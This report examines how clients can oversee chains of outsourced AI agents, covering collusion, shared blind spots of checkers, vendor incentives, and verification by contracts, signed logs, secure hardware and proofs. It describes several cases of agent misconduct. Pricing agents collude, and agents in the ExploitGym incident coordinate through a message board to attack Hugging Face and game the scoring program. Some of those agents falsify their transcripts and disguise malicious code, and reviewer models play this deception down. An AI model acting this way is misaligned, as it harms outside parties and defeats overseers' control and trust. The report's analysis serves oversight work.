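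A client or regulator can't determine whether an agent will collude by asking it. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said no. Reading an agent's reasoning may not be enough either. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine models and measured separately whether a model's reasoning reflected what drove its prices and whether it was open about its intentions. The model whose reasoning was most accurate about its pricing still charged more than the competitive price. The most collusive model openly stated that it meant to cooperate, but its reasoning misrepresented how it set its prices.

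Instructions have some effect on collusion, but it is hard to predict. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion. Fish and colleagues told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which in theory should make price cuts more tempting, but the average price barely changed. It was 1.685 with the instruction and 1.689 without it.

In these experiments, the firms that owned the agents gained from high prices, while the agents gained nothing. An ordinary instruction to maximise profit was enough to produce this result. So premise 5 can be true of every agent in a market without protecting the buyer. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department as saying that "'The model did it' is not compliance", so in his view it doesn't excuse the sellers either.

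### The Hugging Face attack

Agents inside one organisation can work together to complete a task in a way that their operator has forbidden, although they have no prices to fix, since they don't sell to one another. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents worked together in this way on a large scale. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes the incident in detail.

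OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. On 8 July some of them found a way to leave messages for each other. About 1,200 agents eventually used the main message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. On 11 July agents began attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and about 700 took part. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running, for reasons METR couldn't establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

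Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what had happened. They had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. They matched each message to the agents that wrote and read it, so they could follow an idea from one agent to the next. The transcripts didn't include the times of individual actions, so the researchers had to estimate them. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that wrote them. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board.

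An investigator of a human conspiracy would rarely get the private reasoning of nearly everyone involved. But agents had deliberately falsified entries in about 7% of these transcripts. The cases METR found were all small, obvious tests, and it couldn't rule out that it had missed less obvious ones. An agent with enough access can therefore damage the trace that premise 1 relies on, even when one company runs everything.

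As METR understood it, the agents' motive was to pass the test. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to complete in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to make the scoring program pass them anyway, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. METR had other agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined when the attack was growing fastest. These classifiers found that 97 of the 100 were interested in the scoring program, and judged this to be the main motive for about 60. The researchers didn't have time to check the classifications closely.

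The agents don't fit Tirole's model well, because some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn something. In 21 of the 100 cases, the agent mentioned helping other agents or the group in its reasoning. A small fraction of the agents kept to their own tasks, but METR didn't notice any that deliberately free-rode on the others' work. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain their behaviour, but the investigation didn't cover how it arose. A tendency to help other agents is useful in a delegation chain, but it could have the same effect as a bribe if the other agent is doing something wrong.

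Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and at least one refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. METR's search of the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none of the roughly 1,200 agents did. In contrast, witnesses who come forward expose more known human frauds than any other source.

OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks because it was testing the agents' ability to carry them out. About 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that it didn't intend to release, and many had a task they couldn't complete honestly. Because these conditions were unusual, the insurer can't infer from the incident how often its claims agents would band together. But METR notes that people have also reported improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents.

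The incident is a strong reason not to relax oversight on the basis of premise 5. OpenAI ran all the agents, had meant to keep them apart and held all the records. An insurer could create a milder version of the same incentive by scoring its agents on how many claims they close each day. If some claims can't be closed honestly in the time allowed, an agent that finds a way to close them without reading the file might share the method with the others.

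OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered. METR didn't examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse. METR had argued before the investigation began that investigations should cover such questions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A full investigation could take weeks or months, and outsiders would need deep access to the company's systems.

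### Leniency towards related models

An insurer might have a second agent review the claims agent's work, perhaps one that runs on the same model because that is the model the insurer has. METR did something similar. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so it used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

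METR found that the reviewing agents "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and had given it a harmless-looking description. The reviewing agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked another reviewing agent to look again, it replied that the first review might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

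METR had no specific evidence that the reviewing agents played down the deception on purpose, but couldn't rule it out. It also didn't compare them with reviewers built on an unrelated model. A long transcript written from one agent's point of view might sway any model, and perhaps a tired person too. So this is good evidence that model reviewers can be too lenient, but weak evidence that they are especially lenient towards agents built on a related model.

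Goel and colleagues tested the effect of similarity more directly in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They measured how much different models' mistakes overlap and found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for the judged models' accuracy. A human inspector may overlook a colleague's mistake out of loyalty or because he will need a favour later. A model can overlook one without either motive, since a reviewer that would itself have misread the 8 as a 3 will not flag 3 March as an error.

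### Two checkers that miss the same errors

When two agents make the same mistake for the same reason without coordinating, the failure is correlated, but it isn't collusion. Either way, the client may see two approvals of a wrong answer.

Suppose each of two checking agents misses a fraction p of errors. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same error with probability p². The correlation ρ measures how far their misses go together, from 0 when they are unrelated to 1 when they are always the same. For two checkers with the same miss rate, it is defined as

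ρ = (probability that both miss − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

Rearranging this gives

probability that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p).

If each checker misses 10% of errors (p = 0.1) and their misses are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), 1% of errors get past both. If the correlation is 0.5, the share rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

If 1% of the insurer's 10,000 daily claims contain an error, there are 100 errors a day, and one checker lets ten of them through. The table shows what a second checker adds.

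| Correlation | Both miss | Errors left per day | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 1.9 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 5.5 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 9.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 10% | 10 | 0% |

A poor second checker can be more useful than a good one if its misses are less correlated with the first checker's. Suppose the first checker misses 10% of errors and the second misses half, independently of the first. Together they miss 5%, slightly less than the 5.5% missed by two checkers that each miss 10% with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses. A clerk who reads quickly and overlooks a lot might therefore be a better second reader than another copy of the agent.

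The insurer could try to lower the correlation by choosing models from different developers, but this may help less than it hopes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The ρ in the formula is a different measure, which depends on how often both models are wrong rather than on whether their answers match. Models from the same developer had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. A careful client would probably choose these larger, more accurate models.

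An insurer that runs both checkers can measure the correlation between their misses, for example by planting 1,000 errors in old files and giving the files to each checker separately. If each misses 100 errors and 55 of those are the same, the correlation is 0.5. The result applies only to the kinds of error the insurer planted. People share blind spots too, especially if they had the same training, so the insurer should run the same test on its clerks before assuming that their misses are unrelated.

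The insurer usually can't do this with an opaque vendor. A vendor may advertise that a second agent checks every letter but deliver only the final date. The insurer can measure how often that date is wrong, but it can't tell whether the second agent contributes anything or whether it is a copy of the first.

### The vendor's own interests

A vendor has wages to pay and profits to make, and it writes its agent's instructions. Premise 5 therefore doesn't apply to the vendor, even if it is entirely true of the agent. If the same vendor supplies both the document agent and the agent that checks it, the vendor profits when the checker doesn't report problems. To bring this about, the vendor only has to choose a lenient checker, whereas the worker in Tirole's model has to bribe the supervisor.

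Agents can collude even when their instructions don't mention cheating. In Fish and colleagues' experiments, changing a few lines of the instructions moved prices considerably, though both versions would look harmless to most readers. Reid and colleagues trace the new failures in systems run by several organisations to misaligned incentives. However, they leave out cases in which the people behind an agent break rules they have agreed to, so we can learn little from their study about dishonest vendors.

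A vendor's agent might **favour the vendor's own services**. The document agent might send handwritten pages to the vendor's own reader even though another company's is more accurate, or recommend the vendor's premium service for letters that don't need it. The agent would be following its instructions, and the insurer would see only a finished task and a bill.

*Institutional AI* cites related work by Affonso on online shopping, in which platforms and sellers separately learn complementary strategies that exploit the biases of customers' shopping agents. Affonso calls this "vertical tacit collusion", because it harms customers although nobody has agreed to anything. The work makes self-preference by vendors plausible but doesn't show that vendors of document agents practise it. A client with only the vendor's outputs would also find self-preference hard to prove, because the vendor can nearly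 always give a technical reason for its choice.

A vendor can also **conceal its subcontractors**. This is well documented in human outsourcing, for example in the clothing orders that Caro and colleagues studied. A vendor of agents has similar reasons to do it, such as having too much work or finding a cheaper supplier. It may also want to stop the client from going straight to the subcontractor. Concealment takes no effort, because the A2A agent card has no field for other companies. Nobody seems to have measured whether vendors of agents do this. It would be as hard for a researcher to detect as for the insurer, because a hidden subcontractor leaves no mark on the output.

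The nearest observed misconduct is the model substitution that Zhang and colleagues found among unofficial resellers, though established vendors may behave better.

Finally, a vendor can **bill for reasoning that the client can't see**. Many AI companies charge by the token and count the tokens of a model's reasoning, even when they show the client only a summary or nothing. Suppose the handwriting reader uses 2,000 tokens of reasoning to produce a 50-token answer. If the vendor reports 2,400 reasoning tokens instead, the bill goes up by almost 20% for the same answer. The vendor could also inflate the count without lying, by instructing the model to reason for longer than the task needs.

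In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025), Velasco and colleagues showed that charging by the token gives providers a financial reason to misreport the count, and that customers can't prove it. This can happen even with text the customer can read, because the same words can be split into tokens in more than one way. They also built a method that a dishonest provider could use to overcharge significantly without arousing suspicion. *CoIn* (2025), by Sun and colleagues, proposes a way for an outside auditor to check the token count of hidden reasoning. Both studies show that overcharging is feasible but don't identify any company doing it.

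If the insurer paid a fixed price per letter, the vendor would gain nothing from extra tokens, but it would save money by having the model reason less or by switching to a cheaper one. Paying per token rewards too much reasoning, so the insurer has to measure how accurate the dates are under either pricing scheme.

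## Regaining visibility through contracts, attestation and outside audits

A client that sees only requests, status and results needs its vendor's cooperation to learn more. The vendor can agree to contract terms, provide signed reports or evidence from its hardware, or give an auditor access. Vendors that refuse aren't always dishonest, and their reasons for refusing affect what a client can sensibly ask for.

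### Why vendors keep their systems closed

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for how agents should hand work to each other, gives several reasons for a vendor to keep its agent's workings secret. The agent's intermediate results may be trade secrets. Showing how it works can help attackers, and privacy laws may forbid the vendor to share the data it handles. A client can also send a series of harmless-looking tasks designed to extract the vendor's hidden instructions or copy its model's skills.

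Detailed records create a privacy risk. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day workshop where 30 experts discussed this problem. A medical agent that could make a catastrophic error needs an audit trail, but the trail may contain intimate details about patients, and anyone with access could use it for other purposes.

These reasons don't justify withholding everything. Trade secrecy is a good reason to withhold prompts and weights, but a weak one for hiding that a page went to another company. Other customers' privacy is no reason to withhold the record of the insurer's own letter. The insurer can reasonably ask who handled its letters and what happened to them, even if it never sees a prompt.

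Reid and colleagues recommend shared monitoring that looks for patterns no single company can see, rather than companies demanding that each other's agents be fully inspectable. For example, if five insurers used the same vendor and each found a few odd dates, their combined records might show that the vendor's reader has trouble reading the digit 8.

### Rights to write into the contract

A contract is the simplest remedy, but the insurer has to negotiate it before the work starts. Tomašev and colleagues want the parties to agree in advance how often the vendor reports and whether the client or an outside monitor can inspect data directly. The insurer would want the vendor to keep a record of every handoff and produce it within a few days of a request. It would also want to approve any company that receives its letters and have the vendor hold that company to the same terms. With these terms,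 the insurer would have known about the handwriting reader before the complaint.

EU data protection law already provides some of this visibility. Under Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation, a vendor that processes personal data for a client needs the client's written authorisation before it brings in another processor. If the client has given a general authorisation, the vendor must announce changes so that the client can object. Customers' letters contain personal data, so a vendor that secretly passed them to another company would probably be breaking the law. The rule helps the insurer find out which companies are in the chain, but it doesn't help the insurer check how well they read the letters.

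A right to records is of little use if the records can't settle the auditor's question. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) extends the framework of Nian and colleagues from single actions to companies' general claims about their agents. Zhao argues that an auditor can check a claim only if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

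The vendor could meet this standard by claiming that every page its agent sent outside the company in March went to a firm on version 3 of the approved list, and by naming its network gateway's log as the evidence. "We never share your letters without permission" doesn't meet it. One page sent to an unlisted firm would contradict the vendor's claim. To support the claim, the auditor would need evidence that the log recorded every page that left the company. If the vendor had lost the log for one afternoon and the other records showed no violation, the auditor would give the verdict "undecidable" and name the missing record.

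Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record doesn't show what happened. The contract could make the vendor pay for any error whose cause the insurer can't trace because the vendor's records are missing. The vendor would then have less reason to lose records in a dispute.

Contracts are most useful for holding someone accountable. In Tomašev and colleagues' scheme, liability follows the chain of contracts, as it does in human outsourcing. The insurer claims against the vendor, which can't avoid liability by blaming its subcontractor, and the vendor then claims against the handwriting reader's owner. They also suggest that whoever takes on a task should put down a deposit beforehand, which they lose if a dispute goes against them. But the insurer can claim only for errors it knows about.

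### Five dimensions of monitoring

Tomašev and colleagues describe monitoring along five dimensions, each with a lighter and a more intensive option.

| Dimension | Lighter option | More intensive option |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Outcome: check the finished work, such as the date | Process: follow the intermediate steps and the methods used |
| Observability | Indirect: infer progress from effects, such as new files in a shared folder | Direct: ask for status, or receive a stream of events |
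| Transparency | Black-box: see only inputs and outputs | White-box: see reasoning, decision logic and memory |
| Privacy | Full transparency: the agent's operator reveals its data and intermediate results | Cryptographic: the operator proves the work is correct without revealing the data |
| Topology | Direct: monitor only the agent that received the task | Transitive: rely on signed reports about agents further down |

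An ordinary A2A connection lets the insurer ask for status directly, but gives it only the lighter options for target, transparency and topology.

With people, full white-box monitoring is impossible, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest asking for their intentions and reasons. (They wrote "black-box" here, evidently by mistake.)

More monitoring also costs more. Tomašev and colleagues concede that when mistakes have serious consequences, rigorous monitoring could make agents more expensive than people. This weakens the case for agents even if a vendor would agree to every option in the right-hand column.

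### Overseeing the vendor's oversight

The insurer has no contract with the handwriting reader's owner, so Tomašev and colleagues would have it rely on chained attestation. An attestation is a signed statement that something was run or checked. In the insurer's chain, it would work like this:

1. The handwriting reader returns the date to the document agent, with signed evidence of its work.
2. The document agent checks that work and writes a report. In the paper's example, such a report gives a quality score of 0.87 and the computing time used.
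3. The document agent signs the report and sends it to the insurer along with its own results and the reader's attestation.
4. The insurer checks the document agent's work, and then checks from the attestations that it verified the reader's.

The insurer oversees the vendor's ability to oversee the reader, and no longer has to oversee the reader directly. This would let the insurer see more of what each party did, because it would learn that a second company had handled the letter.

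It probably wouldn't have caught the wrong date. The document agent is itself bad at reading handwriting, so it is unlikely to notice the reader's mistake. The insurer might receive the date 3 March with a valid signature and a good score. The vendor also chose the reader and has little reason to report that it chose badly.

For this to work, Tomašev and colleagues want a trusted third party to certify the vendor's monitoring. Buyers in human supply chains also rely on certification, but the Pakistani factory that burned down had received its certificate only a few weeks earlier. A certifier whom the vendor pays would also face the pressures that distorted the pollution audits in Gujarat. And a vendor can replace its model overnight, much faster than a factory can change its building. Jenkins and colleagues therefore want researchers to work out when one certificate is enough, and what should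 trigger a new one after an agent has changed. Certifiers of agents do have an advantage over factory inspectors, because they can run thousands of test letters after every update.

Tomašev and colleagues found that A2A doesn't yet have a standard place for a chain of signatures, a hardware attestation or a proof of computation. As an illustration rather than a finished design, they sketch an extension in which the client specifies the evidence it wants before the work begins, and an agent that can't supply it has to decline the task. An insurer could already write the same condition into a contract.

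### What a signature proves

A digital signature is a mark that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. Log systems often combine signatures with a hash chain, in which each entry contains a short fingerprint of the previous entry. If somebody alters an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry.

Reid and colleagues propose that each company sign the part of the log covering its own agents, and that a shared identity system link the parts. If the vendor and the reader's owner both took part, the insurer could follow its letter through both companies. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a related system whose signed records show which user an agent or sub-agent was acting for.

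Reid and colleagues note that a signature shows only that a company has committed itself to the accuracy of its record, not that the recorded action took place. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) also warns that making a record tamper-evident doesn't automatically prove "authorship, authorization, truthfulness, or correctness". The reader's owner could sign, in good faith, an entry giving the date as 3 March.

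Signatures also can't reveal a missing entry. Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and others, who introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the records an agent's harness kept about itself. A hash chain over those records flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The chain protects whatever the harness records, so a false record can pass the chain's checks.

Zhao therefore wants a second source to record every important kind of action. The vendor's network gateway could record every page that leaves the company, and an auditor could compare this record with the agent's own log. If the gateway shows four pages and the log shows three, somebody has to explain the difference. The vendor also runs the gateway, so the insurer would be safer if the reader's owner also supplied its record of pages received.

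The insurer can also ask the vendor to send it the latest fingerprint from the hash chain every evening. If the vendor then rewrote March's log in May, after a complaint, the insurer could prove it. This would cost almost nothing, but it wouldn't reveal a page that the vendor left out of the log in March.

### Hardware that attests to what it ran

Secure hardware can provide evidence that doesn't depend on the vendor's word. Some processors and graphics chips can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the program and signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The client compares the fingerprint with the one it expects and sends its data only if they match.

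The vendor doesn't have to show the insurer its code. An auditor both sides trust could read the code, confirm that it sends pages only to approved companies, and give the insurer the program's fingerprint. The insurer would then know which program will receive a letter before sending it. This would restore some control over where letters go and make later reruns easier to interpret, because the insurer could tell when the software had changed. To cover the whole chain, the reader's owner would have to use the same kind of hardware.

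The loss of speed can be small. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) found that the protected mode reduced the output of Nvidia's H100 chips by 4% to 8%. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a loss of 1% to 3% on newer chips with carefully configured software, but 30% to 40% with standard settings. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which, judging by its name, has an interest in the technology, so the lower figure may be optimistic for an ordinary vendor. AI companies also have their own reasons to adopt the technology. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents it as a way to protect both the company's model weights and its users' data.

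*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that the client still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the design of the protected area. The vendor or its cloud provider physically holds the machine, so the hardware has to withstand an owner who wants to cheat. The fingerprint identifies the program but doesn't show that it works well.

### Proofs of correct computation

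A proof of correct computation doesn't require trust in a chip. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of its model's weights. With each answer, it sends a mathematical proof that those weights produce that answer from the given input. Some of these proofs, called zero-knowledge proofs, also keep the weights secret.

To produce a proof, software turns the model's arithmetic into a large set of equations, and the provider must show that it knows intermediate values that satisfy all of them. Xia and colleagues describe a common method for checking a long sum, such as those in a matrix multiplication. In each round, the checker sends a random challenge and the provider replies with a short formula. Each round halves the number of terms left to check, so a sum of 2ⁿ terms takes n rounds, and about a billion terms take 30. A false total has almost no chance of passing.

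Until recently, producing these proofs was far too slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights, and calls such methods impractical. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that processes about 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). It was tested on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token. A proof still takes roughly 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model.

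If each of the insurer's 10,000 daily letters came to 1,024 tokens, the total would be 10.24 million tokens a day. One chip would need about 26 hours to prove every reading, so two chips could keep up. Each proof is about 19 megabytes and takes about 21 seconds to check on a single processor thread, so three threads could check each day's proofs within a day. A day's proofs would fill about 190 gigabytes.

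The insurer could also ask for proofs of only a few letters, chosen at random after the answers have arrived. If 10% of the answers differ from what the promised model would have given, a sample of 29 letters has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, and the provider can't produce a valid proof for that answer. Unlike the statistical tests for a swapped model, this check works even when the substitute is closely related to the promised model, provided its answers differ.

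Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context and covers a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and no random sampling. The provider has to serve that version, or the proof may not match its answers. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a competing system, reports that a FlashProve proof checks only one token of a reply by default.

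Solberg's system proves the whole reply for up to 16,384 tokens. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation and costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. Each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that a secret model would leak after about 20,000 proofs. An insurer that requested a proof for every letter would reach that number in two days, so the system suits only models with public weights and auditors who are allowed to see the weights. The system's whole-number arithmetic also changes the model slightly. In one test, the most probable next token matched the ordinary model's at 86.3% of positions.

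The misread date would pass with either system, because the model did read the 8 as a 3. A proof would show that the promised model ran, but would not show that it read correctly or behaved well. It also covers only the model's computation, so other software could have cropped the scan beforehand or changed the date afterwards. The insurer regains the assurance that it is still dealing with the same model, which it needs when it compares test letters from different months.

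### Record-keeping duties in the EU

A client with little bargaining power may hope that the law will require vendors to keep records. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, but legislators have postponed this duty. Zhao reports that it now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

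The EU AI Act may not help the insurer. Annex III's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, so an agent that reads letters about damaged cars probably isn't high-risk. Even for high-risk systems, the Act requires providers and deployers to keep only the logs under their control. The insurer would have to keep its own logs, which stop at the handoff to the vendor. Zhao adds that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

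Jenkins and colleagues see a more general problem. The Act assigns duties to roles such as provider, deployer and importer, and a chain of agents doesn't divide neatly into these roles. Somebody responsible for overseeing the result may need logs that another company holds.

Article 25 of the Act could help some clients. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers that specifies the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A health insurer that built its own pricing system around a vendor's agent could use this to demand records. Regulators can also ask providers of high-risk systems for the logs they control, but ordinary clients cannot.

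### Whom outside auditors work for

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI. If their terms of access allow it, these evaluators could examine weights, activations and traces that clients never see.

The insurer would get only what they publish. If its vendor rented a model from one of these companies, a published finding that the model guesses when a digit is unclear would be very useful. But evaluators of frontier models are likely to concentrate on severe dangers rather than on how a model reads smudged dates. They also wouldn't see the vendor's prompts or its dealings with the handwriting reader.

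Even a thorough evaluation helps the insurer only if the evaluators tested the same model that reads the insurer's letters. Help Net Security points out that an outside evaluator can't normally confirm this. According to Infobae, Anthropic lists this check among the possible uses of FlashProve, along with helping regulators who want companies to serve only approved models. If evaluators published the fingerprint of the model they had tested, a client could ask its vendor for proofs against the same fingerprint and learn whether the evaluation applies to the model doing its work.

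An auditor who works for the client could do more. Zhao advises buyers to ask whether they, or an auditor they appoint, can obtain the records behind a vendor's claims. The auditor could read the vendor's prompts and logs and tell the insurer only the answers to agreed questions, such as which companies received the insurer's letters and how often those companies misread them. This would answer most of the vendor's objections about trade secrets and other customers' data.

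One insurer may be too small a customer to get such an audit. Several clients of the same vendor could share an auditor, and the experience in Gujarat suggests that they should choose and pay the auditor and have a sample of the auditor's work repeated. If the vendor had kept records, the auditor would find the handwriting reader in them. To find out why the reader produced a 3, the auditor would also need access to the company that runs it. The vendor can promise that access only if its contract with that company provides for it.
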